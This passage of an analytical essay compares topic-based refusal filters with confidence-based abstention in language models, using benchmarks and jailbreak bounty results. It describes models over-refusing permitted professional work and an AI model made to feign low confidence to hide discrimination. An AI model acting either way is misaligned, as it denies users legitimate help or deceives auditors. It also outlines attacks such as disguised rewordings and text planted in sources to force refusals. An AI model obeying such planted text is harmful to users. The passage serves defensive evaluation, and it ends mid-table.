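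The test is small, and no expert in the field checked its questions. It also used a single prompt, so the models might abstain more or less often in ordinary use.

### Which failures anyone would notice

Both rules can fail by answering too much or too little, and the failures differ in how easily a designer would find out.

| Failure | Who is likely to notice | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Topic rule misses an unlisted subtype | Probably nobody | Add examples of the subtype and retrain the classifier or model |
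| Topic rule refuses a neighbouring subject | The user, immediately | Add permitted examples from just outside the boundary |
| Confidence rule lets through errors on a new kind of question | Only someone who checks the answers | Grade answers to such questions, then recalibrate or retrain the scorer |
| Confidence rule withholds right answers | The user sees the abstention but not the lost answer | Grade withheld answers too, then lower the threshold if they are good enough |

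Users complain when a model refuses too often, so a company that listens to them will probably hear about it. The company is less likely to hear about answers the model should have withheld, because someone who gets help with a barred subject has no reason to report it, and someone who gets a convincing wrong answer may never find out. A fall in complaints could therefore mean that a rule has improved or that it now lets through answers it should withhold.

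Random checks find the confidence rule's silent errors much more easily than the harmful requests a topic rule misses. If 43% of answers to a new kind of question are wrong, as on NQ-Open, grading 50 of them should turn up about 21 errors. If a topic rule misses 26 harmful requests in a million, reviewers would have to read about 38,000 random requests to find one.

A designer can look for those misses before launch by copying SELECT's method, using a textbook or a database like YAGO to list the barred subject's subtypes and neighbours, then testing questions about each. This won't catch misses on subtypes the list leaves out, but it would expose cases like the Nile, where the model knows the subtype belongs to the barred subject and answers anyway.

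A designer can also monitor a confidence rule's coverage, the share of questions it answers, for early signs of trouble without grading any answers. The Qwen3-14B selector answered 30.9% of TriviaQA questions but only 9.5% of NQ-Open questions. A drop that large is a good reason to check some answers. Steady coverage doesn't prove that the rule is working, because a model can be just as confident about a question that has no answer.

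When the company replaces the main model, the examples it added to fix a separate topic classifier remain useful, but it has to recalibrate a confidence threshold.

No published study seems to have tested both rules on the same requests. The closest benchmark may be CoCoNot, from 2024, which mixes unsafe requests with incomplete, unsupported and indeterminate ones. But it measures whether models comply and doesn't compare rules for deciding when they should. Kirichenko and colleagues deliberately left out refusals based on policy or safety.

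A direct comparison would build both rules from the same set of requests, then test them on requests from new subjects and question types. Reviewers would label each request as barred or permitted and each draft answer as right or wrong, including withheld answers. Until someone does this, we can't tell which rule generalizes better, because SELECT's 19-point drop in refusals and the Qwen3-14B selector's rise in errors from 14.5% to 43.0% measure different things on different questions.

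## Testing both rules against people who try to exploit them

Someone who wants to get past a rule can keep trying requests until one works, so an error rate measured on ordinary traffic poorly predicts how often the rule will fail against that person. The unfamiliar questions in the previous section don't test this either, because nobody chose them to defeat a particular rule.

People have more reason to exploit a rule that refuses by topic than one that abstains when unsure. Someone who wants help growing a dangerous virus gains by hiding the subject of the request, because the model could answer it correctly. Pushing a model past its confidence threshold to learn an obscure birthday gains the user little, since the guess would be right only 20% of the time and a wrong one would mislead the user who asked for it.

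Some users do have a reason to exploit a confidence rule. A customer might want a company's chatbot to say that a fee doesn't apply, whether or not that's true, so they can hold the company to it. A company whose chatbot can make commitments should therefore expect users to attack its confidence rule. In other settings, the people with a reason to exploit the rule are mostly third parties who control what the system reads and operators who want an excuse to turn people away.

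### Disguising a barred subject

Suppose a topic classifier misses 5% of barred requests, and each new wording has an independent chance of getting past it. Someone who tries 20 wordings has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one through. If the miss rate is 0.1%, they would need about 690 wordings for an even chance. Real attackers may need fewer, because they can learn from each block. The certificates described earlier don't apply here because they require that nobody chooses requests to exploit the filter's weaknesses.

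A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on a whole class of barred requests. In a 2025 test of a prototype filter, Anthropic counted a jailbreak as universal only if the model answered all ten forbidden questions in detail.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation of these filters cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The filters also refused 0.38% more harmless queries and added 23.7% to computing costs. Participants in a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws, discovered one universal jailbreak.

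*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the replacement, which checks each reply together with the conversation that led to it. That change alone cut successful attacks by human testers by more than half. Testers made 198,000 attempts on the full system over more than 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability. No attack produced answers to all eight test questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. In a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

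The classifiers therefore gave better protection with fewer false alarms. But they mainly target chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a filter as broad as Fable 5's biology filter at launch would block far more harmless requests.

Disguising a request can also make the answer less accurate. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, some jailbreaking methods lowered the model's accuracy from 74% to as low as 32%. An attacker who gets past the filter this way may not know which parts of the answer to trust. However, the loss varied between methods, and Anthropic thinks attackers can probably find some that preserve more of the model's ability.

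### How Fable's filters held up

Anthropic publishes a long test report with each model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describe attacks on the models' cybersecurity filters:

| Test | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bounty, similar filter on Claude Opus 4.8 | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for a single task |
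| Private bounty, Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| UK AI Security Institute, Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer tasks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker, Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed, against 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual filter |
| Trajectory Labs, a contractor, Fable 5.1 | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | No working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |

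None of these tests found a universal jailbreak. If the 2,000 private submissions were a random sample of all possible attacks, zero successes would put the success rate below 0.15% with 95% confidence. But they came from a small group of verified participants over a short period, so the calculation doesn't apply to a more skilled or patient attacker.

The number of attempts is also a poor measure of difficulty. Government testers at the UK institute needed only hours to get answers to single questions, while the public succeeded twice in 100,000 attempts. The public's task was harder because they had to complete whole tasks and couldn't run highly automated attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. The institute warned that its results were interim and that the time it took doesn't measure how robust the filter is compared with others.

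Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic judged that one of them was work its policy permits. Six others produced no working exploit, and the remaining four produced one only with help from a less capable model, which supplied the decisive steps. Anthropic expects that the weaker model could have done about as well alone, though Anthropic is judging its own product here.

Fable 5.1 resisted the automated attacker about as well as Fable 5 did and blocked much less defensive coding work. Fewer false alarms with no measured loss of protection suggest that the classifier became more accurate and didn't just use a narrower safety margin.

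### Why a wide margin helps

Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and expects its cybersecurity classifiers to withstand attacks by top experts for several days. The safety margin limits what an attacker gains when a classifier fails.

Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1, truly harmful requests score at least 0.8, and a disguise lowers any request's score by 0.3. If the filter blocks scores of 0.6 and above, a harmful request that would have scored 0.85 now scores 0.55 and gets through. If the filter blocks scores of 0.3 and above, the only disguised requests that get through are those that would have scored below 0.6, and none of these are truly harmful. A disguise that lowers scores by 0.6 would get the 0.85 request past both filters, so the lower threshold protects only against weaker disguises.

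Anthropic says the jailbreaks reported for Fable 5 by the end of June 2026, including the one that led to the export controls, were of this minor kind. They got through with ambiguous requests or material in the margin, but did not produce the core harmful behaviour that the filter is meant to block.

After restoring access to the model, Anthropic proposed a scale for grading jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The grade depends on four things: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. If it takes an attacker no further than existing tools, the grade is normally 0, regardless of the other three factors.

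The severity of a jailbreak depends on what other tools can already do, so the same behaviour can get different grades at different times. A jailbreak that made a model find the Log4Shell software flaw in December 2021, before other tools could, would have been serious. Today it would score 0, because scanners now detect the flaw. Counting jailbreaks without considering their severity is a weak way to compare filters.

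### Charging for blocked requests

Anthropic charges for blocked biology requests because repeated attempts would be cheap if each block were free. According to its developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, it also charges for blocked requests to develop competing AI models or to extract the model's reasoning. Anthropic doesn't charge for blocked cybersecurity requests, where its false alarms are more common. Every blocked request counts towards the customer's rate limit, which also slows down probing.

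The charge alone is a weak deterrent for short requests. Anthropic prices Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens, so a blocked request of 400 tokens would cost about a third of a cent if the same billing rule applies. At a miss rate of 0.1%, an attacker would need 1,000 attempts on average, which would cost about $3.20. If each attempt used 100,000 tokens, as in a long software task, the total would be $800. For short requests, the risk that Anthropic notices repeated blocks on one account is probably the stronger deterrent.

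Honest users are also penalized when they are flagged by mistake. Anthropic measured few false alarms in all three categories, but because harmful requests are rare, most of the people flagged may still be innocent.

### Text the user never wrote

An attacker may instead want to make a system abstain when someone else uses it. Fable's classifiers check web pages, files and stored memory as well as the user's message, so a person who controls one of those sources could plant text on a barred subject. For example, a company that doesn't want customers to use AI to compare its contract with a competitor's might benefit if its contract triggered the filter.

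The effects could outlast a single question. According to Anthropic's help page, a conversation in its apps stays with the fallback model until the user switches back, and the filter may trigger again if the cause is still in the conversation. For software that uses Anthropic's automatic fallback, the system keeps a record of the switch for about an hour and can send later requests in that conversation straight to the weaker model. If that model is overloaded, the customer gets a refusal instead. A planted passage could therefore lower the quality of the service and, in the billed categories, raise its cost.

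The user may not easily find what caused the refusal. Anthropic's refusal notice to software developers has fields for the category and an explanation, but none for the passage that triggered the block. A designer could make these attacks less effective by checking each source separately, leaving out the one that triggered the filter, and telling the user which one was left out. Exempting files and web pages from the check would let attackers use them to hide prohibited requests.

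Planted text can also affect a confidence rule. In the RefusalBench tests, models usually abstained when a single source document contained an added contradiction. Someone who can edit a page might therefore stop a system from answering by adding a sentence that conflicts with the rest.

Text can also raise a model's confidence in a wrong answer. If every document that a system retrieves repeats the same false claim, the model may give the same wrong answer in every sample, and semantic entropy would then be zero. Checking the user's identity or intentions wouldn't help, because the user has no part in the attack. The designer has to decide which sources to trust, and should include documents with planted errors when testing the threshold.

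### Turning people away and calling it uncertainty

The operator of a system may also misuse abstention. Suppose a lender uses a model to predict whether applicants will repay, and sends them to a slow manual review when the model's confidence is below 90%. The lender doesn't want customers from one district but can't legally exclude them. It could alter the model to lower its confidence for applicants from that district, then tell them the model is unsure.

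*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser et al., 2025) introduces an attack called Mirage, which trains a model to be less confident about inputs in a chosen region. To an outsider, this looks like ordinary caution, because a good confidence rule also abstains more often on some groups of cases than others.

An auditor can expose the deception by checking the model's calibration. Suppose the lender's model predicts correctly for 95% of applicants from the district but reports 60% confidence in each prediction. The auditor tests it on 20 past applicants from the district. If the 60% were accurate, the auditor would expect about 12 correct predictions, and the chance of 19 or more would be about 1 in 2,000.

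The lender could cheat by showing the auditor one model and using another, or by making up the scores. Rabanser and colleagues therefore add zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a thesis that includes the work, explains that the auditor measures calibration on a reference dataset, and the lender uses the proofs to show that the reported confidence came from the deployed model without disclosing how that model works.

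The check depends heavily on the reference dataset. If the dataset contains nobody from the district, the auditor can't detect the change. Even a few applicants from the district may not be enough, unless the auditor knows which group to examine. Suppose 100 other applicants also have 60% confidence, and the model is right about 60 of them. If the dataset also has 20 applicants from the district and the model is right about 19 of them, its total is 79 right out of 120, or 66%. The gap of 6 percentage points between accuracy and confidence could easily be due to chance in a group of that size.

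Good calibration also doesn't prove that a system is fair. If a lender never collected data on the district, its model might have low confidence in its predictions about residents, and that low confidence might be well calibrated. The auditors would find nothing wrong, but the lender would still turn those residents away.

The check is harder to apply to language models because it requires agreed right answers. A prediction about repayment eventually has one, but a long written reply may not. Proving that a score came from a particular model also takes much more computation than running the model, and the amount grows with the model's size. An operator can also avoid a subject without altering the model, by having the system reply "I'm not sure" whenever a classifier detects that subject. Facebook's canned reply of 2020 worked this way, although the researchers openly described what triggered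 it.

Operators can abuse topic rules too, but if the list of barred subjects is published, outsiders can ask about a subject that isn't on it and see whether the system refuses. An operator that wants to bar a subject without disclosing it would therefore prefer to have the system say it is unsure. This is harder to do if the system reports which rule led to each abstention and someone can check the reports.

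### When an adversary chooses the questions

The statistical guarantees in earlier sections assume that new questions resemble the labelled ones. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) drops that assumption. Its algorithm learns from ordinary labelled examples, then receives test examples that may have been chosen by an adversary with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the algorithm. It abstains on some of them and guarantees a low error rate on the test examples. It also guarantees few abstentions on ordinary examples, which rules out the trivial solution of never answering.

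A simple case shows why this is possible. Suppose the right label is "yes" for numbers inside some unknown interval and "no" outside it. The labelled examples are "yes" for 3, 4 and 6, and "no" for 1 and 9. Every interval that fits these examples includes the numbers between 3 and 6, and none includes anything below 1 or above 9. A classifier can answer safely in those regions and abstain between 1 and 3 and between 6 and 9, where the label depends on which interval is correct. An adversary who sends only the number 2 can make the classifier abstain every time but can't make it give a wrong answer.

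Ordinary examples seldom fall in the gaps once there are enough labels. Among 400 numbers from the same source, at most four can be next to the ends of the interval, one on each side of each end. If 399 are already labelled, including some inside the interval, the chance that the remaining one falls in a gap is at most about 1%.

This result means that abstaining under a confidence rule can protect accuracy even when the questions are hostile. An adversary can still force the model to abstain, which does little damage if it happens only on the adversary's own questions. But hostile text planted in an ordinary request can make the model abstain when honest users ask. The same reasoning supports a safety margin for a topic rule. The filter should block a request if some boundaries that fit its training examples would block it and others would allow it.

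The guarantee depends on conditions that language models don't meet:

- The possible labelling rules must form a class with bounded VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible combination. For intervals it is 2, because no interval can include the outer two of three points and leave out the middle one. Large neural networks can fit so many patterns that a bound of this kind would require an impractical number of examples.
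- The algorithm needs the unlabelled test examples before it decides which to answer. A chatbot has to respond to each request as it arrives.
- The algorithm relies on a procedure that finds the rule with the fewest errors on the training data. Training a neural network doesn't guarantee this.

The paper extends its guarantees to some other settings, but none of these extensions can help a topic rule distinguish a vaccine researcher from a weapon-maker who sends the same text.

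A designer might hope to avoid some of this difficulty by detecting manipulated requests and abstaining on them, without working out what they really ask. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, shows that this is less of a shortcut than it seems. Suppose a detector accepts every genuine input with the right label, and for any altered version within a distance *ε*, either rejects it or still gives the right label. It is then possible to build a classifier that never abstains and is right on every input altered by up to *ε*/2:

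1. Take the altered input and search everything within *ε*/2 of it for an input that the detector accepts.
2. The search must succeed, because the genuine input is within that distance.
3. Whatever it finds is at most *ε*/2 + *ε*/2 = *ε* from the genuine input, so the detector's guarantee means that its label is right.

The search would take far too long to run in practice, but it gives a way to check impressive claims. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the results claimed for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known, so those claims were probably overstated. We should be equally suspicious of a topic filter that supposedly detects every disguise, or a confidence score that supposedly drops whenever someone has tampered with the input.

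The theorem doesn't show that detection is impossible, or even that it takes as much computation as classification. It also requires a way to measure how much an input has changed, and a limit within which the correct label stays the same. For photographs, researchers can limit how much each pixel changes. Text has no equally natural measure, because adding "not" can reverse a request, while a complete rewording can preserve its meaning. Someone disguising a barred request can change every word, so a proof that covers only small edits would not apply to most disguises.

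## Measuring what each rule costs in usefulness

A filter that blocked every request would stop every attack, and a model that never answered would never be wrong, so a designer also has to measure what honest users lose under each rule.

### Over-refusal tests

XSTest (2023) contains 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous. Researchers wrote them by hand and had experts check them. OR-Bench (2024) contains about 80,000 prompts written by language models.

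Safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, fine-tuned three small open models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. The two larger models then refused more than 90% of harmful requests, but their refusal rate for harmless requests that sounded similar also rose above 20%. The two rates rose together because training a model to refuse one kind of request also made it more likely to refuse the other. At one point in training, the smallest model had about a 10% probability of refusing to describe how a hurricane forms.

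The paper's remedy first trains the model to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, using XSTest's 250 harmless questions as examples. XSTest is also one of the paper's five tests of the result, so a good score on it could partly reflect familiarity with the questions, as with any public test that developers train on.

XSTest also measures only the over-refusals that happen when a model misreads a harmless request. A model could answer all 250 questions and still refuse a vaccine researcher because its developer chose to block such requests. To measure how much usefulness a deliberately broad filter like the one on Claude Fable 5 removes, evaluators have to test the model on professional work.

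### Independent tests of Claude Fable 5

Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 before its launch and found that it fell back to Claude Opus 4.8 on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. The rate was only 2% on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work tasks. Anthropic reports a rate of under 5% of sessions for ordinary traffic, which probably contains fewer hard science questions than benchmarks do.

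Evaluators had to decide how to score tasks that a fallback model had answered. Artificial Analysis included the fallback model's answers. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, another testing firm, published one score that included them and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Vals AI did the same for the next version in *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

| Model and test | Fallback answers included | Fallbacks counted as failures |
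|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, overall Vals Index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| Fable 5, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Fable 5.1, overall Vals Index | 67.87% | 66.85% |
| Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 (work at a command line) | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| Fable 5.1, Legal Research Bench | 55.29% | 54.33% |
| Fable 5.1, SRE Bench (keeping online services running) | 22.90% | 10.69% |

Fable 5's overall score fell by only 0.22 points, but its science score fell by almost 38, taking it from 2nd to 94th on that test. A company that chose a model by the overall score would expect the filter to make almost no difference, but any biologists on its staff would lose much of what the company was paying for. Like Anthropic's figure for sessions, the overall score is an average, so a large loss for one profession barely changes it.

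The 38 points come from questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so a user with the fallback turned on would still have got those answers. Anthropic's apps switched models automatically. Developers who used the model through the API got a refusal unless they had enabled the fallback, so the same filter reduced the model's usefulness far more for them.

On SRE Bench, the fallback model helped with 195 of the 262 tasks. The published scores imply that Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone (42%) and the assisted runs solved 32 of the other 195 (16%). The fallback model is weaker, but that may not explain the whole gap, since long and difficult tasks probably give a filter more chances to trigger.

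Leaving refused tasks out of a comparison can completely hide the usefulness a model loses by refusing. Tessl, which sells tools for coding agents, compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 on 917 tasks that both had completed. Fable 5 averaged 92.9 points and Opus 4.8 averaged 92.0. The comparison excluded 26 tasks that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 finished. Counting those as zeros lowers Fable 5's average to about 90.3, which is behind Opus 4.8 unless Opus 4.8 did badly on the 26.

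On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with checkable results, Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks. It passed 22.8% of those it handled alone, close to GPT-5.5's 23.8% and well above Opus 4.8's 15.8%. The software that ran the model recorded each switch to another model in a separate log rather than in the reply. The evaluators had to search these logs to learn which model had done the work, and an ordinary user might never check them.

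The rules around a filter can prevent some uses of a model even when the filter doesn't trigger. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic's 30-day retention of traffic would have exposed its private questions.

Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* compares the model before and after Anthropic added the cybersecurity classifier that ended the export controls. Fable 5's score fell from 61.3% to 59.3% on coding tasks that involved integration, and from 69.7% to 50.3% on tasks that involved diagnosing faults from a running system's data. The model still ranked first overall, so the ranking alone did not show these drops.

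#### What biologists could still get

LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* gives the most detailed results for a single profession. It covers 10,552 runs on biology tasks in September, after the August revision of the biology filter. Fable 5.1 answered only 7 of the 100 tasks in the TxBench-PP benchmark and refused every long task. The August revision therefore seems to have helped people with everyday biology questions much more than it helped professionals.

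Fable 5.1 almost always refused work on pathogens, such as studying how a virus escapes immunity. It never refused tasks on model organisms such as zebrafish and mice, and it helped design methods for processing data. But it refused some work whose danger is less obvious, such as assessing how a person's genetic variants affect their response to a drug.

Outside the biosecurity tests, most refusals came after the model had started work. In the median case it had already run four commands and produced about 1,900 tokens, so the user lost time as well as the answer. The refusal rate also depended on the software running the model. On one benchmark it was 49.3% with a program called Pi and 16.8% with Claude Code. A published refusal rate therefore applies to a particular setup, so a designer should measure it again in the product people will use.

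### Scores that a silent model can win

The cost of a confidence rule is the right answers that it withholds, and some popular scores leave this cost out. *AA-Omniscience*, the factual test that subtracts errors from right answers, produces three main numbers:

- Accuracy is the number of right answers divided by the number of questions.
- The net score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, per 100 questions.
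- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model didn't get right, including those it declined.

A different model led on each measure in the autumn 2026 standings of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, at 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Fable 5.1 with 46. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%.

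Any two of these numbers determine the third, so we can work out roughly what each model did with 100 questions. The third row uses results from an earlier version of the test, which had easier questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 54 |
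| MiniCPM5-1B | 0 or 1 | 1 | 98 | 1% | −1 |
| A model that never answers | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0 |

MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model from the Chinese group OpenBMB, had the lowest hallucination rate on the earlier version of *AA-Omniscience* because it declined almost every question. A user on the model's download page (OpenBMB, *MiniCPM5-1B*) called it nearly ideal for retrieving knowledge and asked how it could beat the leading models with almost no hallucinations. The developers replied that a small model can get this result by often refusing or saying it doesn't know.

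The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions a model either got wrong or declined. An accurate model can have a high rate because each right answer makes the denominator smaller. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 25 wrong and declines 25. Its hallucination rate is 25/50, or 50%. A better model that gets 70 right, gets 20 wrong and declines 10 makes fewer errors, but its hallucination rate is 20/30, or 67%.

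Fable 5.1's hallucination rate rose for a different reason, which is that the model answered more often. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that its accuracy was 67.2%, up from 65.4% for Fable 5, and that its hallucination rate had risen from 63.6% to 72.6%. That works out to about 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones per 100 questions, so the net score stayed level.

Winning by staying silent is harder under the net score, but only if good models score above zero, which is the score for never answering. In November 2025, only four of the 40 models in The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* scored above zero, so a model that never answered would have come fifth. The problem remains among small models. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026), MiniCPM5-1B had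 the best score in its size class at −1, while models that guessed scored between −70 and −89. A user who needs to avoid mistakes is better off with MiniCPM5-1B, but it would hardly ever answer.

The firm's overall ranking also gives credit for not answering. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, by Artificial Analysis, gives accuracy a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5%, so a model that never answered would get 5 points. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the larger MiniCPM5-2B answered 29% of the questions and got 8% right, with a hallucination rate of 22%. Those results would give it about 4.7 points, less than if it had answered nothing.

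A topic filter can lower the hallucination rate too. Fable 5 triggered its fallback on 9% of the questions in AA-Omniscience. Suppose a model gets 65 of 100 questions right, gets 22 wrong and abstains on 13, which gives a hallucination rate of 63%. If a filter then refuses 9% of the questions at random and no other model answers them, the rate falls to 49%, even though the model is no better at recognising what it doesn't know. Evaluators should therefore record which rule caused each abstention.

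Evaluations should report the number of right answers and the number of wrong answers per 100 questions. A model that never answers gives no wrong answers but also no right ones, and a model that always guesses has all its errors counted. Adding the two numbers gives coverage, and dividing the wrong answers by that total gives selective risk. Readers can also apply their own penalty for a mistake. Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones per 100 questions than Carbon, so it is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

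### Who bears the cost

Refusals can differ between groups of people as well as between professions. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2026) took 800 harmful requests from the WildGuardMix dataset and replaced the target of each with a blank. One request asks for a blog post suggesting that a group doesn't deserve good education and health care. The researchers filled each blank with each of 41 groups and sent the resulting 32,800 requests to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B.

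The models refused most often when the target was Mexican, transgender, Jewish or Muslim. They refused less often for Americans, Canadians, French people, men, women and Taoists. The pattern was statistically significant for every model and attribute except gender in GPT-4o.

Every request in the study deserved a refusal, so a low refusal rate for a group means the model protects that group less. The results don't show whether members of any group get fewer useful answers. A filter that reacts strongly to the mention of a group might also refuse harmless questions about it, such as one about Jewish history, but testing this would require a matching set of harmless requests. Khorramrouz and Levy used models from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

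A confidence rule can treat groups unequally even when the request mentions no group. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) studied this on five image and text datasets in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. Abstaining on low-confidence cases raised average accuracy, but it often widened the accuracy gap between groups and sometimes lowered accuracy for one of them.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A model answers 100 questions from each of two groups, and the designer then adds a confidence threshold:

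| | Accuracy without the threshold | Questions answered with it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90% | 80 | 76 right (95%) |
| Group B | 70% | 50 | 33 right (66%) |
| Both | 80% | 130 | 109 right (84%) |

Average accuracy rises by 4 points, but the gap between the groups grows from 20 points to 29, and group B also gets fewer answers. The threshold removes 37 right answers from group B and only 13 wrong ones, because the model is highly confident in many of its mistakes about that group. This can happen when a model relies on a pattern that holds for most people but fails for a minority. Jones and colleagues found that abstaining helped every group after they trained the model to be about equally accurate across groups. A separate threshold for each group could equalise the error rates, but if the confidence score is poor, group B would get even fewer answers.

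### How people respond to a refusal, a hedge or a partial answer

The calculations so far give every abstention a score of zero, but users may react differently to different kinds. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine hedged in the first person, participants agreed with it less often and answered more accurately. They seem to have followed fewer of its wrong answers, but still followed some. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

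By hedging a doubtful answer, a model can reduce the harm it might do without withholding the answer, but only if the model hedges mainly on doubtful answers. If it hedges everything, users can't tell which answers to check.

For topic rules, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people to judge different ways of handling sensitive requests. Compared with a flat refusal, a partial answer with general information but no actionable details reduced negative reactions by more than half. The asker's actual motive had little effect on how people felt about the response.

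These ratings measure satisfaction, which may differ from usefulness. A vaccine researcher might prefer a polite overview of virology to a refusal and still be unable to do the experiment. An evaluator should credit a partial answer only for the part of the task it lets the user complete.

### Putting both rules on one scale

A developer can compare the two rules by counting what honest users receive:

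1. Sample real requests from each group of users, with extra requests from small groups, and set aside any that experts judge to be harmful.
2. Run the model with both rules off and grade every answer, including those that a rule would withhold.
3. Turn on one rule at a time and record whether the user ends up with a right answer, a wrong answer or none, whichever model supplies it.
4. For each group, calculate right answers minus *L* times wrong answers per 100 requests, where *L* is the penalty for an error.
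5. Report each group's score next to an average that weights the groups by their share of real traffic.

Only the developer can carry out the second step for a closed model, because customers can't turn off its filters.

In an example with invented numbers, 50 of 1,000 honest requests come from biologists, the model is right 80% of the time for both groups, and *L* is 1. A topic filter blocks 35 of the biologists' requests and 10 of the others. A fallback model would get 60% of the blocked requests right. A confidence rule withholds 10% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones.

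| Rule | Biologists' score | Everyone else's score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Topic rule with refusals | 18 | 59.4 | 57.3 |
| Topic rule with a fallback | 32 | 59.6 | 58.2 |
| Confidence rule | 66 | 66 | 66 |

The topic rule does worse here because the score leaves out the harm the rule prevents. But the score does measure how much usefulness honest users lose in exchange for that protection. They lose 27 points per 1,000 requests to the topic rule's refusals, and each point is worth one right answer. Biologists lose 21 of those points, although they send only 5% of the requests.

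If one misuse does as much harm as 10,000 right answers do good, the topic rule is justified if it prevents at least one misuse per roughly 370,000 honest requests. Falling back to a weaker model reduces the loss in usefulness to 18 points. If that model gives misusers no useful help, the rule then needs to prevent only one misuse per 556,000 honest requests.

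## Running both rules in one system

A system that can receive harmful requests and produce wrong answers needs both rules, so its designer has to decide how to combine them and what to give the user when either rule blocks an answer.

### The order of the checks

A combined system can handle each request in four steps:

1. A topic classifier scores the request, and the system stops if the score reaches the threshold.
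2. The model drafts an answer.
3. The system works out a confidence score for the draft and withholds it if the score is too low.
4. A topic classifier checks the draft together with the conversation that led to it.

Checking the request first saves computation. If the confidence score depends on ten extra samples, the system avoids generating eleven answers for each request it blocks at step 1. The check on the reply catches disguised requests, because a useful answer usually has to name what the user hid. This check runs last, after the system has removed any doubtful claims, so that it covers the text the user will see. A designer who uses Wagner's two-threshold policy can check answerability before step 2, since the answerability score needs only the prompt.

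Steps 3 and 4 could run in the opposite order. A draft has to pass both, so the same answers get through either way. The amount of computation may differ, though, and the log will contain only the first check a draft failed.

### Calibrating on the questions that get through

The designer should set the confidence threshold using only questions that have passed the topic check, because those are the only ones it will apply to. On the ten invented questions from the first section, a system with a 55% threshold and no topic rule gives seven answers, one of them wrong, for an error rate of 14%. Adding the virology filter removes two of the correct answers, which leaves one error in five answers, or 20%. A designer who had promised an error rate of at most 15% would then break that promise, even though neither the threshold nor the model had changed.

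A confidence threshold set before a topic filter is added can be too lenient afterward if the filter removes a subject the model is good at, as Fable 5's biology filter does. If the filter removes a weak subject, the old threshold will be stricter than necessary and the system will withhold good answers. The topic check on the reply can also shift the error rate. The safest procedure is to run both topic checks on the calibration questions with the confidence threshold off, then set the threshold using only the drafts that pass.

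### 10,000 questions through both rules

Suppose a system receives 10,000 questions, of which 300 are barred. The topic filter catches 270 of those and wrongly blocks 194 of the 9,700 permitted ones, so 9,536 questions pass. The model would get 80% of these right if it answered them all. The confidence rule has a coverage of 75% and a selective risk of 4%, so the system answers 7,152 questions and gets about 286 wrong.

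The table compares using both rules with using one or neither. It leaves out the topic check on the reply and assumes that accuracy, coverage and selective risk are the same for barred and permitted questions.

| Rules | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Barred requests answered | Right answers to permitted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 2,000 | 300 | 7,760 |
| Topic rule | 9,536 | 1,907 | 30 | 7,605 |
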